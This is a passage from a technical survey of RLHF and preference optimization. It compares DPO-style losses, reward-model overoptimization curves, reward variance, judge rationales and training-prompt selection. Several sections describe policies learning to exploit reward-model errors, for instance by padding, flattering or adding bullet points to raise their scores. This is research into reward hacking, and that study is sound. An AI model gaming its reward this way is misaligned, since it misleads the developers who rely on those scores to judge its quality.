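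These results also support the sceptics, because Meng and colleagues found no such advantage for many earlier variants. IPO, KTO and ORPO all scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases. SimPO's own designers tuned it, trying up to 12 combinations of its two special settings but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place in Chatbot Arena, where people vote, but that compares it with the model before SimPO training, not with the same model after DPO.

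Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, where the ranking changed completely. For the two Mistral set-ups, the table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, base | GSM8K, base | AlpacaEval 2, instruct | GSM8K, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 8.4 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 40.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 21.8 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
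| IPO | 11.8 | 27.1 | 20.3 | 39.4 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 38.8 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 42.2 | 24.5 | 36.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 35.3 |

On the base model, ORPO and DPO score almost the same in chat, but ORPO solves nearly twice as many mathematics problems. Meng and colleagues think that ORPO's SFT term preserves mathematical ability. That would also fit ORPO ranking first among Li's 20 losses. On the instruct model, ORPO scores 3.5 points lower than DPO in mathematics. The two set-ups differ in both the starting model and the preference pairs, so either could have caused the reversal.

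A developer choosing a loss for the base model would pick SimPO after testing only chat, but ORPO after testing only mathematics. This supports the claim that the task matters but contradicts the claim that the loss matters little, because training the same model on the same preference pairs with two different losses gave GSM8K scores 20 points apart.

### Eight losses with the same tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) combined careful tuning with several model sizes. They tuned eight offline losses with the same hyperparameter search, which covered at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They also moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate earlier stage and added a $\beta$, which ORPO normally lacks.

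In preliminary runs on Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 when it followed a separate SFT stage and its loss had no SFT term, compared with 14.8% in its original one-stage form. Keeping the SFT term after the separate stage lowered the score to 13.4%. The SFT term, which may protect mathematics in the results of Meng and colleagues, therefore seems to lower chat performance, at least when the model has had SFT first.

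After tuning, the main difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the scores of the two answers. The other four are pointwise losses, which separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored 19.0 to 21.5% and the pointwise losses 13.5 to 17.3%. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on both chat benchmarks.

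Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the other losses perform about as well as DPO or worse. On Arena-Hard, SimPO beat DPO by 2.5 points and ORPO beat it by 1.9, but each score has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. In a similar setup on Llama 3 8B, Meng and colleagues had found SimPO 7.5 points above DPO and ORPO 5.1 points below it. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave all the losses the same hyperparameter search and changed ORPO's form, which brought the three scores much closer together.

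The gap between the two families depended on both model size and task. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 87% to 93% of comparisons, whichever of the eight losses was used. On the harder chat data, neither family was clearly ahead at this size. A clear gap appeared only in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained on the chat data.

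Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation based on model capacity. A pointwise loss, unlike a pairwise one, uses some of that capacity to raise or lower the scores of all answers to a prompt together, which does not change their order. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity to do this and still rank the answers well. On a task that is too hard for the model, neither kind of loss can teach it the difficult comparisons. The wasted capacity therefore reduces quality only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their theory covers training on fixed pairs and may not apply to online training.

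If this explanation is right, size and task partly determine how much the loss matters, so ranking the three is misleading. For a chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a fixed set of pairs, the tuned results favour a pairwise loss. A developer using one of the four pairwise losses would probably gain more from tuning $\beta$ and the learning rate than from switching to another.

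## The case that the reward model limits the result

Online training optimizes the policy for the reward model's score, which only approximates quality. If a padded or flattering answer scores higher than a better one, further updates train the policy to pad or flatter. On this view, the reward model's errors limit how good a policy PPO, GRPO or online DPO can produce, so a developer should improve the reward model before anything else.

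One result from the 2024 study seems to contradict this. Ivison and colleagues built three reward models that beat their original on direct tests, but only one produced a better policy overall. Either the reward model limits the policy less than this view implies, or the direct tests miss something that matters in training. Later experiments partly support both explanations.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

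Measuring overoptimization with human labels is expensive because a single curve needs many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. They used it to label pairs of answers from the policy, trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

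They optimised in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, without any training. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method.

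In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. Under these formulas, best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost its whole gain by twice that distance. PPO peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and has lost its gain by about 2.7 times that distance. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

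Larger proxy reward models allowed the true reward to reach a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because proxies trained on fewer barely beat chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

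Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would. They warn that this may depend on their settings. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods need different KL limits.

Random errors alone would not produce the fall after the peak. Suppose the proxy's score equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting answers for a high score then yields, on average, a fraction

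$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

of the apparent gain. With equal variances, half the gain is real, and quality keeps rising at half the rate of the score. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as a type of answer that the proxy consistently overrates and the policy learns to write.

The gold standard in these experiments is itself a reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. The curves therefore show how a small reward model diverges from a larger one, and the divergence from human judgement could start earlier.

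### Overoptimization without a reward model

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still overoptimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of DPO-type methods by their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting the loss for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

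The limit remains without a separate reward model, because the policy's implicit reward comes from the same finite set of labels and can be just as wrong about answers unlike the labelled ones.

### How far a set of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

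$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The bound treats alignment as choosing the best answer from a set of candidates. The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers. If a fraction $p$ of them suit the prompt, the labels cannot support a better choice than the best of about $2pM$ answers. A KL budget of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers. The smaller of $2pM$ and $e^K$ limits the gain, so once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving the policy further only adds a risk of overoptimization.

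If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, it would grow slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%, and doubling that to 600,000 would add less than 3%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The proxies chose among up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart. A straight line in $M$ explained only 57%. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$.

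The experiment supports diminishing returns more firmly than this formula. Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so $M$ and the variety of prompts grew together. Their proof also assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to that of any other, so comparisons provide no information about unlabelled answers. A real reward model is useful because it generalises to those answers. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

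### Correct rankings with tiny gaps

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. But accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which policy-gradient training depends on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures these gaps by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt.

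Suppose a policy gives three answers, A, B and C, with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which wrongly puts C above B. If the policy stores one adjustable number for each answer, the gradient for an answer is its probability times the amount its score exceeds the average. The table shows the result of one update with a step size of 1.

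| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Probability of A afterwards | Average quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.334 | 0.501 |
| 1, 0, 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.19 | 0.403 | 0.547 |

Average quality starts at 0.5, so the less accurate reward model improves the policy about 40 times as much in this step. Small gaps also affect where training ends. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the first set of scores gives A a probability of 37%, compared with more than 99.9% for the second.

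Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. To raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, policy-gradient training needs time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start. The two variances in the example differ by a factor of 2,800, so their lower bounds differ by a factor of about 14. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score.

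"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost entirely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The inaccurate model trains the policy quickly because it gives one good answer a much higher score than every other answer. Accuracy is still useful, because a reward model that gave the high score to a bad answer would train the policy just as quickly toward that answer.

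### Separating accuracy from variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many training pairs came from the policy's own answers. The table shows three of these, along with the true reward and a constructed reward model that keeps the true order but shrinks many of the gaps. All the scores have the same overall scale.

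| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

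The constructed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. Early in training, optimizing one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than optimizing the true reward directly. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell. Early gains in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

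Those correlations rest on six reward models. In three similar experiments with a smaller policy, the correlation between variance and gains in true reward was weaker, at 0.26 to 0.41. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers also rose together across the five trained models, so only the constructed model clearly separates them. Razin and colleagues made it by dividing the scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from those prompts. This demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but someone is unlikely to train such a reward model by accident.

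The last two columns show that a benchmark built from other models' answers would rank the reward model trained only on the policy's answers last of the five, although that model was the most accurate on what the policy wrote. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained their proxies on pairs of the policy's own answers.

### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale between the two reward models in the example. For a group containing A, B and C, the scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the scores of 1, 0 and 0.2 become 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. After the same single step, the accurate reward model now gives slightly higher average quality than the inaccurate one (0.632 compared with 0.615).

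The division would also undo the construction in the RLOO experiment, since dividing all of a prompt's scores by 1,000 leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Razin and colleagues used two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO's advantages are opposite in sign and have the same size however wide the gap between the scores is, so only the order of the answers matters. Their main experiment is therefore weak evidence about GRPO.

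GRPO's division does not help if the gaps between scores are smaller than the reward model's errors, because it also enlarges noise, as Chang and colleagues found in Amazon's search stage. If each score carries a random error of about 0.02, responses scored 0.51 and 0.49 will often be in the wrong order, and GRPO will compute full-sized advantages from that order. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all rewards by a constant did not change their results, but a constant, unlike GRPO's division, does not equalise the spread of rewards across prompts.

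They did run GRPO in another experiment, which paired four public reward models with several starting policies. The table gives the gain in true reward for three 1-billion-parameter policies, averaged over three runs. The numbers in the headings are the reward models' scores on the original RewardBench.

| Starting policy and algorithm | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | GRM-Llama (90.9) | Tülu 2 (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
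|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia SFT, RLOO | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia SFT, GRPO | 0.131 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama 3.2 SFT, RLOO | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 SFT, GRPO | 0.290 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, RLOO | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, GRPO | 0.150 | 0.159 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

The best reward model changed with the policy. GRM-Llama has the highest RewardBench score but was best only for the Instruct model. The Tülu 2 reward model, which Ivison and colleagues trained, gave the Llama SFT model the largest gain under RLOO and the smallest under GRPO. But the four GRPO results for that policy are too close to rank, so GRPO may only have removed an advantage that the wider gaps provided.

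High reward variance did not make up for poor accuracy. RM-Gemma had the highest variance for all three policies, and the scores it assigned rose the most under both algorithms, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the prompts used to test it, so a single figure can be misleading. The Tülu 2 reward model scores 16 points below GRM-Llama on RewardBench, but on UltraFeedback's prompts and answers it agreed with the true reward 86.0% of the time, compared with 83.8% for GRM-Llama. The policies were trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so the RewardBench score was a poor guide to how the Tülu 2 reward model would do in these runs.

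### A benchmark that predicts selection but not training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for it. Accuracy benchmarks should therefore predict best-of-n results better than they predict training results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they predict each.

Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give the one good answer a higher score than three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished requests from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them.

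For the best-of-n test, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model generated 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, and 113 reward models each picked one answer per question. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it picked. Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same SFT model with PPO. The table groups those 17 by starting model and preference data.

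| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, data including Tülu's preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu-based, only Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct-based | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu-based, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

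The policy scored 54.1 before PPO, and Tülu 3's own DPO model scored 60.3. The results with deliberately poor reward models show that a bad enough reward model limits the policy, and the worst one left the policy far worse than it was before PPO. But among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The lowest-scoring one, at 49.8, produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the highest, at 68.7, produced one that scored 59.8, so something other than the reward model's accuracy was limiting those policies.

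The PPO results from the three Llama-based reward models are harder to explain. These models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the SFT model's answers, so they evidently ranked the policy's initial answers well, but training against them improved the SFT model by at most 2.3 points. Unfamiliar prompts cannot explain the poor results either, because one of the three was trained only on Tülu's preference data, which supplied the PPO prompts, and the policy trained against it still reached only 56.4.

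A narrow spread of scores could explain the difference, since it would slow PPO without affecting best-of-n, but Malik and colleagues do not report the spread for these runs. The policy may also have learned to produce answers that the Llama-based models overrated. In a separate test, reward models ranked text from their own model family somewhat higher than other reward models did, so a Llama-based one might have pushed the policy towards text resembling Llama's. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Each policy's result comes from its best checkpoint, so a late collapse does not explain the gap.

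Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should start from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages they compared differ only in post-training, because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model. They tested only reward models that use the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, a restriction that excluded other model families. Reward models from other families can work. GRM-Gemma gave the Pythia policy its largest gains under both algorithms, and Amazon's RLHF stage for Rufus-Air used a Qwen-based reward model on a Z.ai base model. Neither case included a matched reward model for comparison, so a matched one might have done better.

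They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Developers would apply that recipe to the policy's own SFT model, using preference data with prompts like those in training.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models explain a judgement before giving it, so the explanation can be checked too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as judges for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both training runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

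Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to judges that reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. Suppose a judge chooses the warmer answer to the user who is panicking about a presentation, but explains that it has more bullet points. An accuracy test counts this verdict as correct. During training, the policy can then raise its reward by adding bullet points without becoming kinder or more helpful. On the three benchmarks, the rationale missed the reason given in a reference explanation for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

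The judges in the two runs differ in many ways, so the runs cannot establish the cause. Lai and colleagues therefore trained new judges. One version earned a reward for every correct label, while the R-Align version earned it only if a second model also found that the rationale matched the reference. The table gives results on a pairwise form of RewardBench 2 and the trained policy's average on eight other benchmarks, which started at 53.9.

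| Judge | Correct label | Correct label and reason | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 82.7 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on labels | 89.2 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 87.9 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, trained on labels | 88.1 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter judges give the clearest evidence. Training the judge on labels raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but did not improve the policy. R-Align training reached almost the same accuracy and improved the policy by 2.1 points. Scores rose in mathematics, coding and two of the three chat tests, while instruction following fell from 30.3 to 26.9. At 14 billion parameters, training on labels made the judge's reasons much worse, yet the policy did slightly better than with the untrained judge, which the theory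 does not predict.

Lai and colleagues report that the share of verdicts with both the right label and the right reason predicts the policy's average well, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 across the three benchmarks, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for label accuracy alone. This contrast depends heavily on the RRM-32B run, the only one that collapsed. Without that run, correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure and 0.65 to 0.81 for label accuracy. Label accuracy therefore predicted the other six runs fairly well but did not predict the collapse.

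The reference explanations are another weak point, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote them and judged whether other models' rationales matched them. A rationale that gives a different but valid reason could count as wrong. A written rationale also may not reflect what produced the verdict.

### Testing a reward model in its recipe

A reward model's size and its score on a fixed benchmark stay the same wherever a developer uses it, but its accuracy on the answers it scores and the variance of its rewards depend on the policy and the training prompts. Accuracy and variance can therefore change during training as the policy changes. The algorithm affects how much each property matters. Best-of-n only requires the reward model to rank answers correctly. RLOO also requires gaps between rewards that are wide enough to learn from, while GRPO can work with small gaps if they are reliable.

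A developer can check much of this before a full run by sampling the policy's answers to the real training prompts, having a trusted judge rank some of them, and measuring the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores on that sample. This check would have missed the problem with the Llama-based reward models if it began only after the policy had changed during training. A short training run with an independent test of quality is safer, since the reward itself kept rising in both of Lai and colleagues' runs.

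The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that a reward model limits the result when it is inaccurate on the policy's own answers, gives them nearly the same score, or has errors that the policy can learn to exploit. When it has none of these faults, as seems true of the nine matched models in the PPO experiment, a higher benchmark score may not improve the result.

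## The case for choosing training prompts carefully

Ivison and colleagues ranked training prompts last among the four components because changing them moved the average score least. But the mixed prompts that lowered a Llama 2 policy's score by 0.4 points lowered their Llama 3 policy's score by 6.9, and mathematics prompts helped mainly with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Large gains and losses can cancel out in an average. If one new set of prompts suits the reward model and adds 5 points, while another doesn't and loses 5, the average effect is zero, but a developer who picks the second set ends up 10 points behind one who picks the first.

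Training prompts are worth choosing carefully, even when the reward model and the algorithm stay the same, because they determine which tasks the policy is trained on and which of the reward model's scores it learns from.

### What a prompt changes

A reward model's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the user who is panicking about a presentation asks for advice in exactly three sentences. A reward model trained on choices between warm and brisk answers may score a warm five-sentence answer highest. Each update on this prompt then trains the policy to ignore the limit, although the same reward model would do no harm on the original request, which had no limit.

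A prompt can also be too easy or too hard. If all the policy's answers to a prompt get the same score, the policy learns nothing from it. For a pass-or-fail reward, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) measures how informative a prompt is by the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This variance is highest at $p = 0.5$. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, the chance of getting both passes and failures is 99% at a success rate of 50%, 57% at 90%, and 15% at 98%.

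Those percentages are the same for success rates of 10% and 2%, but hard prompts become more informative as the policy improves, because its success rate on them rises towards the middle of the range. Its success rate on easy prompts is already above the middle and moves further away. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* therefore sets its limits to keep more of the hard prompts.

For the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues dropped problems that the policy never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. They repeated the check during training, so problems that had been too hard could enter once the policy began to solve them. They credit the stage's gains more to this kind of filtering than to the details of the algorithm, but they base that judgement on experience, not an ablation.

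Finally, the prompts need to cover the model's intended uses. Every update changes parameters that the policy also uses for other tasks, so training only on requests for reassurance could make its code worse, with no coding prompts to correct the damage. Covering all the intended uses can conflict with the need for accurate rewards, because the reward model may score some of them inaccurately.

### Amazon's trials for its RLHF stage

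Amazon encountered this conflict in the last stage of Rufus-Air, where a public reward model supplied all the rewards. Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three preference datasets and first used that reward model to score the answers stored in the datasets. The table shows how much higher the chosen answers scored than the rejected ones, on average, and the result of training on the prompts.

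| Source of prompts | Prompts | Length of chosen answers (tokens) | Lead of chosen answers | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 1,055 | 5.0 | Not reported |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 439 | 6.7 | Reward rose slowly; science and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF, unfiltered | 112,052 | – | – | Coding and instruction following got worse |
| HH-RLHF, filtered | 75,815 | 79 | 4.2 | Used for the final model |

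During training, the reward model could not consistently score the policy's answers to HelpSteer3 prompts. Yet HelpSteer3 looks the most promising on the stored answers, because the reward model separated its chosen and rejected answers most widely. It also covers more varied and complex tasks. Telling apart two stored answers of different quality may be much easier than ranking several similar answers from one policy.

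Chang and colleagues also found instruction-following and agentic prompts unsuitable for this stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex constraints. Amazon had already trained those abilities in earlier stages, mostly with rewards that a program could check. A developer with only a general reward model would have had to either leave out those prompts or train on unreliable scores.

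The filter on HH-RLHF removed about a third of the records, those whose stored answers were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. This is an odd way to choose prompts, since the policy never trains on the stored answers. Records with bad answers may also have had bad prompts, but Chang and colleagues do not explain why removing these records protected coding ability.

The final model's gains on Arena-Hard v2 came from the whole RLHF stage. Chang and colleagues describe the prompt trials without a table of scores, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of prompts contributed to those gains or how much harm the other prompt sets did.

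### Five million extra prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a much larger set of prompts would help. Their team at ByteDance added about five million prompts, mainly on mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing, to an original set of one million. A policy with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their internal tests after PPO on either the original set or the enlarged one.

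For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference, the best of several answers from the SFT model. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. The policy scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that led the reward model to score them too highly. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

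Pre-PPO keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and adds them to the original million. On a policy with about 150 billion parameters, it raised the score on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. Training first on mathematics and coding brought the score to 35.4. With both changes, human graders' scores rose from 64.4 to 67.6.

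Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. This supports the idea that the higher-scoring prompts did harm, though a run with a random 10% would have tested it more directly. The benefit is modest, and some of the gains that Shen and colleagues report for individual skills do not match the scores beside them.

A high score is a warning sign only if the policy can get high scores for bad responses. Shen and colleagues saw a slight further improvement when they restored the mathematics and logic prompts that their rule had excluded, presumably because known solutions made the rewards for those prompts more reliable. Test scores kept rising throughout training on tasks that a program checked. They rose until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model could compare responses with a known solution, and began to fall after about step 2,100 on tasks where it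 could not. The choice of prompts therefore also determines which kind of reward the policy trains on, and how soon that reward is likely to fail.

### Prompts on which the judgements agree

Apple tries to find prompts with reliable rewards before training starts. For its preference data, graders choose between answers and also rate each answer's overall helpfulness. On prompts where the graders struggled to rate helpfulness, they also often disagreed about which answer was better, which suggests that some prompts are hard to judge.

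Apple trained a separate reward model to estimate cohesion, its term for how well the two kinds of judgement fit together. Suppose the graders prefer the warm answer to the nervous speaker. Cohesion is high if the model also predicts a higher helpfulness rating for the warm answer and the ratings implied by its predicted rewards match the graders' ratings. When cohesion is low, a reward on that prompt is less trustworthy.

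Apple groups each prompt with others of similar meaning and picks the most cohesive prompts in each group. This should keep the set broad, whereas taking the most cohesive prompts overall could leave out entire subjects that are difficult to judge.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that its new set of text prompts led to gains over Apple's previous set of 4% on Arena-Hard, 7% on AlpacaEval and 5% on Math500, and a 1.3–2.0% rise in human graders' overall satisfaction. These gains aren't measured against a random selection from the same pool, so other differences between the old and new sets could account for some of the improvement.

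### Preference variance

A prompt with trustworthy rewards may still teach little if the policy's answers are all about equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this for DPO. They sample $n$ answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model and calculate

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

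where $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$. The result is zero if all the scores tie and approaches 0.25 if every comparison is lopsided. Three answers to the presentation prompt with rewards of 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0 have a preference variance of about 0.11. Asked whether it is an AI assistant, the policy might give three near-identical answers with rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for which the variance is about 0.001.

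Guo and colleagues offer a proof that the size of DPO's gradient on a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. In the theorem, they calculate this variance from the policy's implicit rewards, which are all zero when DPO begins. The variance is then zero for every prompt, but DPO still learns from labelled pairs, so the bound as stated cannot hold at that point. They use a separate reward model to select prompts, and the support for the method comes from their experiments.

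They split two collections of prompts by preference variance and trained two models with DPO on the half with the highest variance, the half with the lowest and a random half. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
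| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

Training on the highest half always gave the best results, but its lead over the random half ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The lead was larger on Chatbot Arena's unedited user conversations than on UltraFeedback, perhaps because the conversations contain more prompts from which a model learns little.

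Each training pair consisted of the policy's answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, so prompts with high variance also supplied pairs with wide reward gaps. Guo and colleagues therefore compared their method with choosing prompts by the widest gap, using two other datasets and three reward models. Choosing by preference variance gave higher scores in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In one of them, though, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance gave a score of 35.1, compared with 35.0 for the half with the lowest.

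The paper's most striking result comes from UltraFeedback's original pairs, where training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The paper presents this as a way to save on human labelling, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's pairs. It also doesn't report a run on a random 10%, so some of the gain may come from training this model on less data.

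A reward model's errors can widen the spread of its scores, so a wide spread doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which studies tasks without checkable answers, compared two ways of finding prompts that no longer challenge the policy. Judging the policy's answers in pairs worked better than looking for a low spread of scores.

### When hard prompts help

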